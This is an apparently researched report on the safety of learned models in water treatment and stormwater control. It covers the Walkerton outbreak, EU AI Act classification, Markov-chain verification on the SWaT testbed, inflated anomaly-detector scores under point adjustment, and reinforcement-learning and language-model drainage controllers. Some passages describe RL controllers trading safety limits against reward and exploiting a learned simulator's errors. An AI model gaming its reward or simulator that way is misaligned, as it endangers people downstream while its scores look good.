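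In May 2000, heavy rain washed bacteria from cattle manure into a well that supplied Walkerton, an Ontario town of about 5,000 people. The contamination, which probably began on 12 May, overwhelmed the small amount of chlorine that the operators were adding. A laboratory reported it to the utility on 17 May, but the utility's manager did not tell the health authorities and assured them that the water was fine. The health authorities warned residents on 21 May, after people had fallen ill. Seven people died and about 2,300 became sick.

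Justice Dennis O'Connor, who led the public inquiry, concluded that continuous chlorine and turbidity monitors at the well would have prevented the outbreak. The operators were supposed to measure the chlorine every day, but they often skipped the test and wrote down invented values.

A learned dosing model probably would not have helped in Milwaukee or Walkerton. Milwaukee's plant had changed coagulants several months earlier, so a model trained on its older records would have learned doses for the wrong coagulant. A model trained on Walkerton's chlorine log would have learned from made-up numbers. The cheap instruments that were missing or out of use would have helped more.

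No widely known outbreak has been traced to a machine-learning model in a public water supply. This is at most weak evidence that such models are safe, because few plants let them act without an operator, and a model that caused a few hundred extra infections a year would probably go unnoticed.

### Limits, alarms and operators

A dose limiter with a fixed range prevents gross overdoses and stops the model from turning the pump off, but it does little to prevent underdosing during a storm, because a range wide enough to include the dose for a flood also includes the dose for a clear day. Engineers can reduce this problem by making the minimum permitted dose rise with turbidity, as long as the limiter uses a different sensor from the model.

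Independent alarms are the most valuable protection because they respond to poor water quality whatever its cause. A turbidimeter after the filters can trigger a diversion or a plant shutdown, as can a chlorine analyser further downstream. A soft sensor is a poor substitute because, if it uses the same inputs as the dosing model, a single faulty reading can cause a wrong dose and also make the estimated result look normal.

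Operator approval is the usual safeguard for advisory tools, but operators can come to rely too much on a model that is usually right, as drivers did with Autopilot. CISA, the US cybersecurity and infrastructure agency, raises this concern in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which it wrote with other US agencies and agencies from six allied countries. Operational technology is the computers that run physical equipment, such as pumps and valves.

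CISA warns that staff who rely on AI can lose the skills to run a plant by hand, and recommends training them to check its output against other sensors. Regular jar tests would help staff keep those skills and check a dosing model's output. CISA also advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, because problems can escalate before anyone notices them. It recommends that they set safe operating limits, watch for a model becoming less accurate as conditions change, and decide in advance when the plant will return to conventional or manual control. It says large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

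This is sound advice, but it is voluntary and gives no numbers, such as the size of dosing error that should trigger a return to manual control. The binding American requirements are still the ordinary ones on turbidity and disinfection, which apply whether a person or a model chose the dose. They set standards for the plant's results but do not require anyone to test the model on flood conditions before using it.

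### Which models the European rules cover

The European Union's AI Act regulates the AI system itself. It classes AI as high-risk when the developer intends it as a safety component in the supply of water. High-risk systems must meet requirements for risk management, data quality, documentation and human oversight. It is unclear whether a dosing model counts as a safety component.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act in July, excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, efficiency or automation. However, a system does qualify if its failure would endanger health and safety. On a plain reading, many dosing models would qualify because a wrong coagulant dose can let parasites through, even if the vendor sells the model as a way to save chemicals.

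The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), published in May before the amendment became law, are narrower. They count a system as a safety component only if it directly protects the "physical integrity" of the infrastructure, and they exclude tools that only support or optimise its operation. This test fits a burst main better than contamination by a parasite, which doesn't damage the pipes. Under the guidelines, assessors should also consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm, so a plant with good independent alarms might have a stronger case for not classifying its dosing model as high-risk.

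For water, the Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page lists an AI pressure sensor and a system that predicts sewer overflows affecting drinking water. The overflow example suggests that contamination counts even when nothing breaks, but neither example involves dosing, so they do not settle the question. Under the guidelines, having an operator oversee a system is not enough to take it out of the high-risk class, as the law firm ADVANT Nctm (2026) points out.

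The size of the utility may matter more than any of this. Under the draft, the rules cover only utilities that a national government has designated as critical entities. Another law firm, McCann FitzGerald (2026), notes that the same system is not classed as high-risk when any other organisation uses it. A utility serving a town the size of Walkerton might well not be designated, even though small utilities tend to have the fewest staff and instruments to catch an incorrect dose.

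The amendment also postponed the high-risk rules for water supply from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The technical standards meant to explain how to comply are also late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

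## Verifying a water treatment plant from its operating records

A treatment plant's control computers record levels, flows and pressures at every stage, often once a second. In *Towards 'Verifying' a Water Treatment System*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2017) tried to use such a record to come close to proving that a plant stays within its limits. They worked on the Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT) at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. SWaT is a small working plant that produces about five gallons (19 litres) of treated water a minute, according to *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026).

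An ordinary proof would start from equations that model the plant's physics and chemistry. Experts from Singapore's public utility had tried to write such equations by hand and failed after months of work, because the tanks, valves and chemical reactions were too complicated.

### The plant and its limits

Raw water enters a tank, and the plant then doses it with chemicals and pushes it through ultrafiltration membranes. Ultraviolet lamps remove the chlorine, and much finer reverse-osmosis membranes clean the water further. A sixth stage uses some of the clean water to flush the ultrafiltration membranes.

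The plant has 25 sensors and 26 actuators, such as pumps and valves. Each stage has a programmable logic controller, an industrial computer that reads the sensors and switches the actuators. A second controller takes over if the first fails. Each controller runs only a few hundred lines of code.

Every sensor has an operating range. For example, the raw-water level should stay between 500 and 1,100 mm, and the pH after dosing between 6 and 9. If a reading falls outside its range, the controllers may adjust a valve or pump to bring it back. If the readings indicate a safety violation, the controllers can shut the plant down, and technicians have to inspect it before it restarts.

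Shutdowns protect the plant but take a lot of time and money. Wang and colleagues therefore asked how often readings leave their ranges, rather than whether they ever do. A typical property is that, in the long run, a level is above its upper limit less than a fraction *r* of the time.

### From a log to a Markov chain

A Markov chain is a set of states with a probability of moving from each state to every other. Wang and colleagues learn one for each property:

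1. They reduce each moment in a training record to a yes or no, such as "is the level above its limit?"
2. A learning algorithm groups moments by their recent history of answers. It looks further back only when the longer history noticeably changes the prediction of the next answer.
3. They calculate the share of time the chain spends in unsafe states in the long run. If that share is below *r*, they report the property as verified and present the chain as evidence.
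4. If the share is above *r*, they turn to a separate test record. If the reading is out of range for more than *r* of that record too, they report a violation, with a confidence level.
5. If the test record stays within *r*, they conclude that the yes-or-no question was too crude. They add another question and return to step 1.

The last step, abstraction refinement, finds a move that is more probable in the chain than in the test record. It then trains a classifier to separate the moments when the move happened from those when it did not, and the classifier's rule becomes the new question. Suppose a tank is nearly full for 1,000 minutes, with the inlet valve open for 100 of them, and its level exceeds the limit in the next minute 20 times, always with the valve open. Asking whether the valve is open splits one state with a 2% risk into one with a 20% risk and one with none. If the classifier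 finds no useful rule, the method stops without an answer.

*Automatically 'Verifying' Discrete-Time Complex Systems through Learning, Abstraction and Refinement* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2016) described an earlier version of the method, which needed records of many separate runs. Restarting a water plant that often is impractical, so the 2017 version uses two long records of normal operation, one of 80 hours for training and one of 58 hours for testing. The learning used one reading a minute.

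### A chain with three states

Here is an invented record of a tank level over 5,040 minutes, or three and a half days.

| State | Minutes in state | Over the limit in the next minute |
|---|---|---|
| *A*: over the limit now | 40 | 20 (50%) |
| *B*: under now, over a minute ago | 20 | 5 (25%) |
| *C*: under for at least two minutes | 4,980 | 15 (0.3%) |

Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the long-run shares of time in the three states. Time in each state has to balance the moves into it, so

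*a* = 0.5*a* + 0.25*b* + 0.003*c*
*b* = 0.5*a*
*a* + *b* + *c* = 1

The solution is *a* = 0.8%, *b* = 0.4% and *c* = 98.8%. If the property allows the level to be over its limit 1% of the time, the chain satisfies it.

The 0.8% is also 40 ÷ 5,040, the share of the record spent over the limit. A chain fitted to one long record nearly always reproduces that share. The chain adds a description of how the plant comes to exceed the limit. In this example, a level that has just come back under the limit has a one-in-four chance of exceeding it again immediately. An engineer can review a chain this small, or use it as a runtime monitor.

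The weak point is the move from *C* to *A*, because it happened only 15 times. If those crossings were independent, the 95% range for their expected number is about 8 to 25, which puts the long-run share between 0.4% and 1.3%. The record contains nearly 5,000 minutes of evidence about normal operation, but the answer depends on those 15 crossings, and a safer plant would have even fewer.

### What the 47 answers rest on

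Wang and colleagues checked 47 properties of 24 sensors.

| Result | Properties | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | 24 | The chain's long-run share was within the threshold |
| Violated | 4 | The chain and the test record both showed the reading out of range too often |
| No chain learned | 19 | The reading never crossed the limit in the training record |

No property ended with a failed refinement. "Undecided" would be a more accurate description of the 19 than "safe", which is how Wang and colleagues regard them on the limited data available. By the calculation used for crash-free miles, 80 hours without an excursion rules out, with 95% confidence, only excursion rates above about one every 27 hours.

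The 24 verified properties are also weaker than they sound. Wang and colleagues set each threshold 20% above the frequency in the training record, and a chain learned from that record tends to reproduce the same frequency. For example, the flow into the raw-water tank was above its range 23.7% of the time in the record, so the threshold was 28.5%, and the chain gave 23.7%. One conductivity sensor in the reverse-osmosis stage was above its limit 99.8% of the time, so its threshold was 100%, and that property also counted as verified. The test would be meaningful if the thresholds came from the plant's reliability requirement, such as the number of shutdowns a utility can accept, which Wang and colleagues note is possible.

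Another problem is that the method uses the test record only after a chain has failed, so it never checks a verified result against that record. For the conductivity of the water in the dosing stage, the chain gave 64.7%, below the threshold of 72.5%, but the reading was above its limit throughout the test record. For one reverse-osmosis flow, the chain gave 3.6% and the test record 32.4%. Comparing every chain with the test record would have exposed both mismatches with almost no extra work.

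Rare states caused a different error. Seven flow and pressure readings were below their ranges for about 1.1% of the training record, a little under an hour, yet their chains gave this state a long-run share of zero. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the chains generalise well, since the test record also contains no low readings. Another possible explanation is that the plant was in this state only once, perhaps while starting up. If a record contains no move into a state, the chain has no route into it and gives it a long-run share of zero, however long the plant spent there. If the low readings did come from starting up, a plant that restarts every few weeks will return to that state.

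The four violations involve one water-hardness reading and three pressures. Wang and colleagues suggest that they occurred because the plant had not settled into steady behaviour within seven days. For the pressures, a unit error is at least as likely. One sensor's range is 2 to 3 bar, or 200 to 300 kilopascals, but the property tested was "above 30". If the log is in kilopascals, the limits for the ultrafiltration pressure are correct, but those for the three violated pressures are 10 or 100 times too low, and a healthy plant would exceed them nearly all the time.

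The calculation on each chain is mathematically sound, but its result applies to the plant only if the chain models the plant correctly, as the 2016 paper states. For the model to be correct, the plant's behaviour must not drift, the log must include every variable that matters, and readings must be frequent enough to catch short excursions. The learning algorithm is certain to find the right chain only with unlimited data, and Wang and colleagues leave to later work how much confidence a limited record supports. Their records also cover only normal operation, so they contain no evidence about faults or intrusions.

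### Scoring detectors on the same plant

The testbed's operators published those seven days of data together with data from four days on which they attacked the plant. Researchers have since used the data to compare learned detectors of faults and intrusions. Most of these detectors learn what normal operation looks like and flag readings that depart from it. *SRLR* (2025) reports that about 12% of the test readings were recorded during attacks.

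The usual score is F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses:

F1 = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

Many papers first apply *point adjustment*, which credits a detector with every reading in an event if it flags any of them. Suppose a record of 1,000 readings contains one event lasting 120 readings. A detector flags 20 readings at random, and two of them fall inside the event.

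| Scoring | Hits | False alarms | Misses | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading by reading | 2 | 18 | 118 | 0.03 |
| With point adjustment | 120 | 18 | 0 | 0.93 |

*Anomaly Detection for Multivariate Time Series on Large-scale Fluid Handling Plant* (2022) makes a reasonable case for this rule, arguing that plant staff need to know whether a detector caught an event and that the number of readings it flagged hardly matters. But the rule counts one lucky flag as 120 hits and each false alarm as only one error.

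*An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) keeps the sensible part of point adjustment by combining the share of events detected with the share of flagged readings that are correct. The random detector in the example would score 0.18 on this combined measure. On the Singapore data, random scoring achieved 0.92 with point adjustment, compared with 0.87 for the study's best learned detector. On the combined measure, random scoring achieved only 0.12, compared with 0.70 for the learned detector.

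Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, found the same reversal and added simple methods to the comparison.

| Detector | F1 with point adjustment | F1 reading by reading |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.963 | 0.218 |
| Anomaly Transformer, a deep network | 0.941 | 0.765 |
| GDN, a graph neural network | 0.866 | 0.810 |
| Principal component analysis, a linear method | 0.895 | 0.833 |
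| Flag any reading outside its normal range | 0.234 | 0.231 |

Flagging every reading would score about 0.22, so the range check was barely useful as a detector. The linear method beat all the deep networks when scored reading by reading. These scores overstate how well the detectors would work in a plant, because each used the alarm threshold that worked best on the test data, which a plant cannot know in advance. Sarfraz and colleagues also call the Singapore dataset flawed and want researchers to stop using it as a benchmark.

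### Re-evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use both the dataset and point adjustment. *DARTs* (2025) reports all its results with point adjustment. *Scale-Robust and Global-Aware Representation Learning for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports scores with and without it, and one detector, MtsCID, falls from 0.84 to 0.01 without it. The best detector, STAGER, scores 0.87 without adjustment, compared with 0.78 for a method that simply measures the distance to the nearest normal reading. The improvement is real but modest for the added complexity.

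*LEARN-TS* (2026) uses the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises performance over all alarm thresholds. Random guessing scores about 0.12, the share of readings under attack. Four recent models, including two built on language models, scored lower, between 0.08 and 0.10.

Better scoring rules help only if researchers report their results honestly. In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) tested the rules proposed to replace point adjustment on six other benchmarks. With a single random run, guessing did not score high often enough to make any of the rules unreliable. But when Lyu kept the best of three random runs, guessing scored within 10% of the best real detector on a quarter of the data series in the main benchmark under one popular rule, affiliation F1. Scores based on precision and recall were mostly unaffected.

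A detector with a good score for detecting attacks may also be poor at identifying the type of behaviour involved. Operators need that information because they may have to stop a pump at once for a sudden spike, but can recalibrate a drifting sensor over several hours. In *Between Zeros and Ones* (Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues, 2026), a detector's average F1 on the Singapore data fell from 0.85 to 0.38 when the detector had to identify the type of behaviour as well as the presence of an attack.

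For a working plant, the most worrying result is the false alarm rate that Shi, Xiang and colleagues report in *Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026). They set the alarm thresholds of five detectors so that 1% of normal training readings would exceed them. On normal readings from the test period, four of the detectors raised alarms about 80% of the time. The plant's normal behaviour had shifted between the two periods. The fifth detector, GeCo, derives a model of the process from normal operation and raised alarms 1.3% of the time.

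One remedy is to update the detector's baseline for normal operation, but a long attack can then become part of that baseline. On the Singapore data, regular updates helped one of the five detectors separate attacks from normal operation but made GeCo much worse.

As with a car's emergency braking, false alarms can far outnumber real ones when dangerous events are rare. *Ti-iLSTM* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.983 on test data in which 45% of the sequences are anomalous. The detector caught 99.2% of the anomalous sequences and wrongly flagged 2.1% of the normal ones. If only one sequence in 1,000 were anomalous, the same rates would produce about 21 false alarms for every real one, and operators would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

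A fairer comparison counts what each detector catches at the same fixed false-alarm rate. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) compares 11 detectors this way on a simulated chemical process and a real sodium test facility. With false alarms limited to 0.1%, the classical statistical methods caught every instance of six of the seven simulated disturbances. The detection rates from the simulation did not hold at the real facility, where the neural networks did worst. Neither process treats water, but the result is a good reason to test a detector on the plant that will use it. At one reading a second, a 0.1% rate would still produce about 86 false alarms a day.

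### Mass balance and interlocks

Some relationships in a water plant are simple enough to check without learning anything. Water that enters a tank either leaves it or raises the level:

change in level = (inflow − outflow) × time ÷ area of the tank

Suppose 2.5 cubic metres of water an hour flow into a tank with an area of 1.5 square metres while the outlet pump is off. The level should rise by 28 mm a minute, so something is wrong if the sensor stays at 700 mm for ten minutes. A range check would find no fault because 700 mm is well within the range of 500 to 1,100 mm, but the real level would pass 1,100 mm after about 14 minutes.

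A condition like this, which must hold whenever the equipment works properly, is called an invariant. The check needs a tolerance because meters are imperfect. A 2% error in the measured inflow would shift the predicted level by 33 mm an hour, so a leak that lowers the level more slowly than that could go unnoticed. The check can also pass when several readings are wrong but consistent with one another.

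Engineers can learn invariants from data when they do not know the equations. *SRLR* uses symbolic regression, a search for formulas that fit the data, to recover the relationships between the Singapore plant's sensors and actuators. An engineer can read such a formula and reject it if it makes no physical sense, which is much harder with a neural network. A formula that fits one week of operation by chance may still fail in the next season.

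A hard interlock acts instead of raising an alarm. A float switch wired to the inlet pump's power supply stops the pump when the water gets too high, whatever the controller commands or the ordinary sensors read. Technicians can test it by lifting the float. The Singapore plant's shutdown rules run in its controllers and depend on the ordinary sensors, so a level reading stuck at 700 mm could stop them from working.

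Interlocks are the best choice when one measurable quantity indicates the danger and stopping is safe, as with an overfull tank or excessive pump pressure. Like the limiter on a chemical dose, they offer little protection against harm within the permitted range. Each unnecessary trip also causes a shutdown. A learned chain could help by estimating how often trips will occur, with less at stake if the estimate is wrong.

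If a plant meters its flows, mass balance is the better way to find faulty sensors and large leaks. A city's pipes have few meters. Vaquet and colleagues note that utilities increasingly use machine learning to detect leaks in these pipes because it requires less engineering knowledge, but that methods for locating the leaks still rely mostly on hydraulic models.

Learned detectors are most useful where nobody can write the equation, such as for interacting chemical reactions, or where every reading stays within its range and so, as Blakely points out, no limit alarm goes off. Until a detector has shown a low false-alarm rate on recent data from the same plant, it should prompt an operator to take a sample or check an instrument, but should not be able to shut the plant down.

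## Learned control of storm drains and sewers

During a heavy storm, a person or an automatic controller has to set the valves, gates and pumps of a drainage network every few minutes. Holding water in a basin protects the streets and streams below it, but the basin may overflow if the rain continues. Releasing the water early makes room for more rain but can flood a neighbourhood downstream. Many older cities have combined sewers, which carry sewage and rainwater in the same pipes. When these pipes fill up, untreated sewage spills into a river, an event called a combined sewer overflow.

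Most networks use simple control. A basin typically has an outlet of fixed size, and a pumping station starts its pumps when the water reaches one level and stops them at a lower one. Engineers can check such rules easily, but the rules ignore forecasts and spare capacity elsewhere in the network.

### Training by trial and reward

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by letting it try actions and scoring the results. At each step the controller reads the state of the network, such as its water levels, chooses an action, such as a valve setting, and receives a numerical reward *r*. Training adjusts the controller to maximise

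*r*₁ + *γr*₂ + *γ*²*r*₃ + …

where the discount factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. They have to count for something, because closing a valve can earn a reward now and cause a flood an hour later.

The controller learns which actions are bad by trying them, and early in training it may choose half its actions at random. Researchers therefore train it in a simulator, usually the US Environmental Protection Agency's Storm Water Management Model (SWMM). Copying past operators would avoid the random trials, but *Accurate, Efficient, and Explainable Deep Learning Approaches for Environmental Science Problems* (2026) notes that historical records include gate and pump schedules that led to floods.

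### Eleven basins in Ann Arbor

In *Deep reinforcement learning for the real time control of stormwater systems*, Mullapudi, Lewis and colleagues (2020) simulated 11 connected basins that drain 4 km² of Ann Arbor, Michigan. They trained their controllers on a single storm that drops 63.5 mm of rain in six hours, a storm that occurs there about once in 25 years. They aimed to keep each basin below its flooding level of 3.5 metres, and its outflow below 0.10 m³/s to protect the stream from erosion. They also set a normal operating level of 2 metres.

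They began with one basin and tried three rewards.

| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| +1 for outflow within the limit, −1 for outflow above it, −10 for flooding | No stable strategy after 5,000 simulated storms; the valve opened and closed rapidly |
| Highest at exactly 0.10 m³/s, falling smoothly on either side | Outflow mostly below 0.14 m³/s, with rapid valve movements near the end |
| Highest for an empty basin, with graded penalties for high water and excess outflow | Stable after 3,500 storms; steady outflow of about 0.15 m³/s |

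The third controller performed best. It kept the valve 54% open for the whole storm, so a valve fixed in that position would have achieved the same result.

Controlling three basins was much harder. With 101 possible positions for each valve, there are more than a million combinations, so Mullapudi and colleagues let the controller move each valve by only 5% at a time. The controller still had no stable strategy after 25,000 simulated storms and about 52 days of computing. A modified neural network earned more reward but kept switching between strategies, so they used its best run. In that run, the controller left two valves almost fully open and held back water only in the basin furthest upstream while the others drained.

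They then tested this controller on 70 synthetic storms, ranging from 1-year to 100-year events and lasting from five minutes to 24 hours. It made little difference in small, short storms, but it clearly outperformed a network with no active control in 10-year or larger storms that lasted more than two hours.

That standard is easy to meet, and a simple rule called equal filling did better than the learned controller. It adjusts the valves so that every basin is full to the same fraction, and it kept outflow within the limit without flooding. Mullapudi and colleagues suggest that learning may be more useful in large networks with several goals, where engineers struggle to tune rules by hand. That may be true, but their own method already had trouble when they went from one basin to three. They also acknowledge that they cannot give explicit guarantees about the neural network's actions.

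### A reward is a price list

A specification can forbid outflow above 0.10 m³/s, whereas a reward can only discourage it. Under the third reward, raising the outflow from 0.10 to 0.15 m³/s lowered the score by 0.5 points per step, and letting the water pass the 2-metre operating level lowered it by 2.5. The controller can therefore score higher by exceeding the outflow limit by 50% if this keeps the water below that level. The second reward was positive for any outflow between 0.05 and 0.15 m³/s, so the controller earned points even while breaking the limit.

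The difference matters most in rare storms. Suppose a city has 1,000 ordinary storms and one extreme storm in a century, and engineers reward a controller for reducing total overflow. The controller learns to hold water in the basins longer and release it slowly to the treatment plant. This reduces overflows in ordinary storms, but the basins are still partly full when the extreme storm arrives. The volumes below are invented.

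| Overflow in a century (m³) | Fixed rules | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ordinary storms | 2,000,000 | 1,200,000 |
| One extreme storm | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Total | 2,005,000 | 1,220,000 |

The learned controller cuts the total by 39% but makes the worst flood four times larger. It would fail a specification that no storm may spill more than 5,000 m³. To rule it out through the reward instead, engineers would have to count each cubic metre from the extreme storm more than 53 times as heavily as one from an ordinary storm, and include the extreme storm in the training.

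Discounting can also lead a controller to give too little weight to a later flood. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a decision every five minutes, a penalty 24 hours away counts for about 6% of its full value. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) warns that adding safety to the reward can produce a controller that is neither safe nor optimal.

### A no-overflow rule for a pond

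Goorden, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Safe and Optimal Control Strategies for Storm Water Detention Ponds*, made "no overflow" a specification for a pond near Aarhus, Denmark. Their software, UPPAAL STRATEGO, first finds the valve settings that always leave a way to avoid overflow, for any rainfall within 10% of the forecast. Reinforcement learning then chooses among those settings to keep the water in the pond for as long as possible, so that polluted particles settle.

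When simulations began with the water 1 metre above the pond's permanent level, the pond overflowed in one of ten runs with its existing fixed outlet and in none with the learned controller. However, the controller kept the pond emptier, and the penalty for poor settling rose by 22%. When the pond started at its permanent level, that penalty fell by 18%. When it started at 1.5 metres, the software reported that no safe strategy existed. Such a report is useful because it gives the operators time to warn people downstream.

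The guarantee applies to a simplified pond and to rain within the forecast range. The specification also left out the discharge limit in the pond's permit, which is 95 litres a second. The widest valve setting releases 1.5 times as much, so a strategy can satisfy the no-overflow rule and still break the permit.

The printed inputs do not match the results either. About 5 mm of rain on 0.59 hectares is roughly 30 m³ of water, which would raise this pond by less than a centimetre, but the simulated water rose by 2 metres in the run that overflowed. The paper probably contains a misprint or a unit error, so it is better evidence for the method than for the safety of this pond.

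Goorden, Larsen and colleagues (2024) returned to the problem in *Optimal control strategies for stormwater detention ponds*, where the controller minimises the duration of overflow instead of ruling it out. The controller therefore has an objective even when no safe strategy exists, but it can again trade overflow against other objectives.

*Safe and Near-Optimal Gate Control* (2026) applied the same software to a fjord gate on Denmark's west coast. In three simulated scenarios of three days each, the learned controllers kept the water within a safe range of 25 cm, while a baseline controller let it go up to 2 cm outside that range. The researchers trained only one controller per scenario, so the results don't show how much performance varies by chance between training runs.

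### Storms missing from the record

A 100-year storm is so large that any given year has a 1% chance of one. If the years are independent,

chance of no 100-year storm in 30 years = 0.99³⁰ ≈ 74%

Most 30-year records do not contain a 100-year storm, the storm that matters most. There is a 22% chance that a record contains exactly one, which makes the storm look like a 30-year event. If a network has not flooded in 30 years, its record rules out, with 95% confidence, only flood rates above about one every ten years.

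Engineers fill the gap with design storms, which are synthetic storms with a chosen total rainfall, duration and pattern over time. They estimate the size of the largest ones by extending a curve fitted to smaller storms, much as the extreme-value methods for road crashes extend a curve fitted to near misses. The curve becomes out of date as the climate changes. If the yearly chance of a given storm rises from 1% to 2%, the chance of at least one in the next 30 years rises from 26% to 45%.

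A design storm also does not specify how full the basins are when the rain starts. That level depends partly on the learned controller, and in the Danish study it determined whether any safe strategy existed. Testing every storm on empty basins would miss the extreme flood in the invented example. Mullapudi and colleagues included one test with two storms in a row, but a thorough test would need many such pairs.

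The simulator is least reliable in extreme storms because engineers have few measurements to calibrate it against, and debris can block a pipe that the simulator treats as clear. A controller trained to get good results from a learned simulator, like the one in *Accurate, Efficient, and Explainable Deep Learning Approaches for Environmental Science Problems*, can also learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes.

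Dantzer and Kerkez (2025) note that severe storms often cause both flooding and communications failures. They propose giving the small computer at each valve an approximate model of the whole network so that it can keep making sensible decisions after losing contact.

### Overrides, limits and fallbacks

The strongest protection is a model-based override, also called a shield or safety filter. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) defines a perfect filter as one that intervenes only when the proposed action would take the system out of the set of states from which it can stay safe.

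Suppose a basin has room for 600 m³. Engineers assume that inflow will be at most 1.5 m³/s for the next 15 minutes, and the valve can release 1.0 m³/s when fully open. The learned controller proposes closing the valve for five minutes. The basin would gain 450 m³ in that time, and another 300 m³ in the next ten minutes even with the valve fully open. It would overflow, so the override rejects the proposal. With the valve half open for the first five minutes, the basin would gain 300 m³ in that time and 300 m³ in the next ten minutes, which would just fill it, so the override allows any setting from half open to fully open.

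As with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the proof holds for any learned controller but depends on the assumed worst case. If the inflow is 10% higher than assumed, the half-open valve lets the basin overflow, although a fully open valve would have prevented it.

| Protection | What it guarantees | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on actions | No valve setting or sudden movement outside the permitted range | The valve obeys, and the range suits every storm |
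| Model-based override | Water stays below its limit | The model, sensors and valves are accurate, and inflow stays within the assumed worst case |
| Fallback to fixed rules | Familiar behaviour after the switch | Something detects the problem in time |
| Tests on synthetic storms | Acceptable results in the storms tested | The simulator is accurate |

Some of these protections can interfere with each other. If a valve may move by only 5% every five minutes, it takes 100 minutes to open fully, which is too slow for a cloudburst. An override that does not account for this limit would rely on the valve opening faster than it can.

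A fallback also has to start from the water levels that the learned controller left. If the basins are already full, the fixed rules may cause a flood that they would have avoided if they had been used from the start.

Building an accurate override can be as hard as building a good controller. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* approximates its shields from samples, so its controllers are statistically safe but have no absolute guarantee. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains a filter without first building an accurate model, and keeps the filter's structure simple enough to certify. The evidence for this method is so far numerical.

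*Combined Sewer Overflow and flooding Reduction through a Safe Real-Time Control* combines five learned controllers with a model-based one and selects a safer action than a single learned controller would. The safest of the proposed actions can still cause a flood, so the abstract's claim of guaranteed safety is too strong.

Controllers that use no learning can also come with proofs. *Performance-Guaranteed Reference Tracking With Power Directionality Constraints* (2026) presents a valve controller for watersheds with provable performance relative to a simple control law that the engineer chooses. A utility considering a learned controller should ask how much better it is than a controller of this kind.

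### Language models and storm warnings

*From Rule-based to Agentic* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses large language models to operate seven pumps at two stations in a simulated combined sewer network, based on a real one in eastern China. The system had no reward training on the network it controls. One model converts official weather warnings into estimates of when, where and how hard it will rain. A second combines these estimates with sensor readings and written engineering advice, then recommends which pumps to start early.

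Ordinary program logic keeps the existing level-based rules in control until an hour before the expected rain. It then checks rainfall and water levels, and follows the recommendation only if every check passes. Otherwise, the fixed rules stay in control.

Tian and colleagues tested the system on ten real storms from 2015 and 2016 and measured flooding and sewer overflow together.

| Controller | Total over ten storms (m³) | Reduction in individual storms |
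|---|---|---|
| Existing rules | 1,166,000 | |
| Language models | 264,000 | 69.1% to 90.6% |
| Predictive control | 172,000 | 78.9% to 95.3% |

Predictive control simulates the next 30 minutes under many pump schedules and uses the best one. Here it had perfect rainfall forecasts and knew the water level everywhere. Each decision took more than 1,000 seconds, but one was due every 600 seconds, so it could not have run in real time and serves as a benchmark for what was possible.

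The language models achieved their smallest reduction, 69.1%, in the storm that caused the most flooding and overflow under the existing rules. Ten storms are too few to establish a pattern, but weaker performance in worse storms would be the most worrying one for a safety engineer. Every test storm also came with an official warning. Without one, the system would keep using the existing rules and bring no benefit. The test does not show what a badly timed warning would do.

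Four different language models performed about equally well, so the checks and instructions around the model seem to matter more than the choice of model. But replacing words in the instructions with synonyms changed the results. Even for the least sensitive model, the standard deviation was 4.8% of the average performance. An engineer who rewords the instructions should therefore repeat the storm tests, as a developer must after retraining a network.

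### South Bend's smart sewer

South Bend, Indiana, has used sensors to manage its combined sewers since 2008. The city began with 110 wireless sensors under manhole covers, using technology that University of Notre Dame researchers had developed. The system has since grown to more than 165 sensors and 13 automated gates and valves, and operators can override it at any time, according to Wastewater Digest's *Smart Sewer Technology Satisfies EPA Consent Decree, Saves City $400 Million*.

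South Bend's control method is conventional optimisation. Xylem, which supplies the system, describes the method in its case study *City of South Bend* as "trading available sewer capacity in real time" and moving water to under-used parts of the network. The case study does not mention machine learning, so South Bend's results are evidence for sensors and coordinated gates but do not show whether a learned controller would be safe.

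Xylem reports that overflow volume fell by 80%, or roughly 1 billion gallons (3.8 million m³) a year. The company is comparing volumes before and after the change, and it does not explain how they were measured. If 1 billion gallons is 80% of the original volume, the city started at about 1.25 billion a year, but the US Justice Department says it discharged more than 2 billion a year before 2012. A cut of 1 billion from 2 billion is only 50%. UNITRACC's *City of South Bend*, another version of the case study, gives a reduction of more than 70%.

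Construction Digest credits the reduction to the smart sewer and the first phase of the city's construction programme together. To isolate the effect of automated control, engineers could run the same recorded storms through a calibrated model twice, once with the automated gates and once with the old fixed settings, and check the model against measured overflows. Using the same storms in both runs would also remove the effect of wetter and drier years.

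The financial benefit is clearer. Landers (2021) reported in *Civil Engineering* that South Bend agreed with the federal government in 2012 to a plan estimated to cost $863 million. The city later negotiated a revised plan with the help of the sensor data, at a cost of about $276 million, compared with at least $700 million for the work remaining under the old plan, according to the Justice Department.

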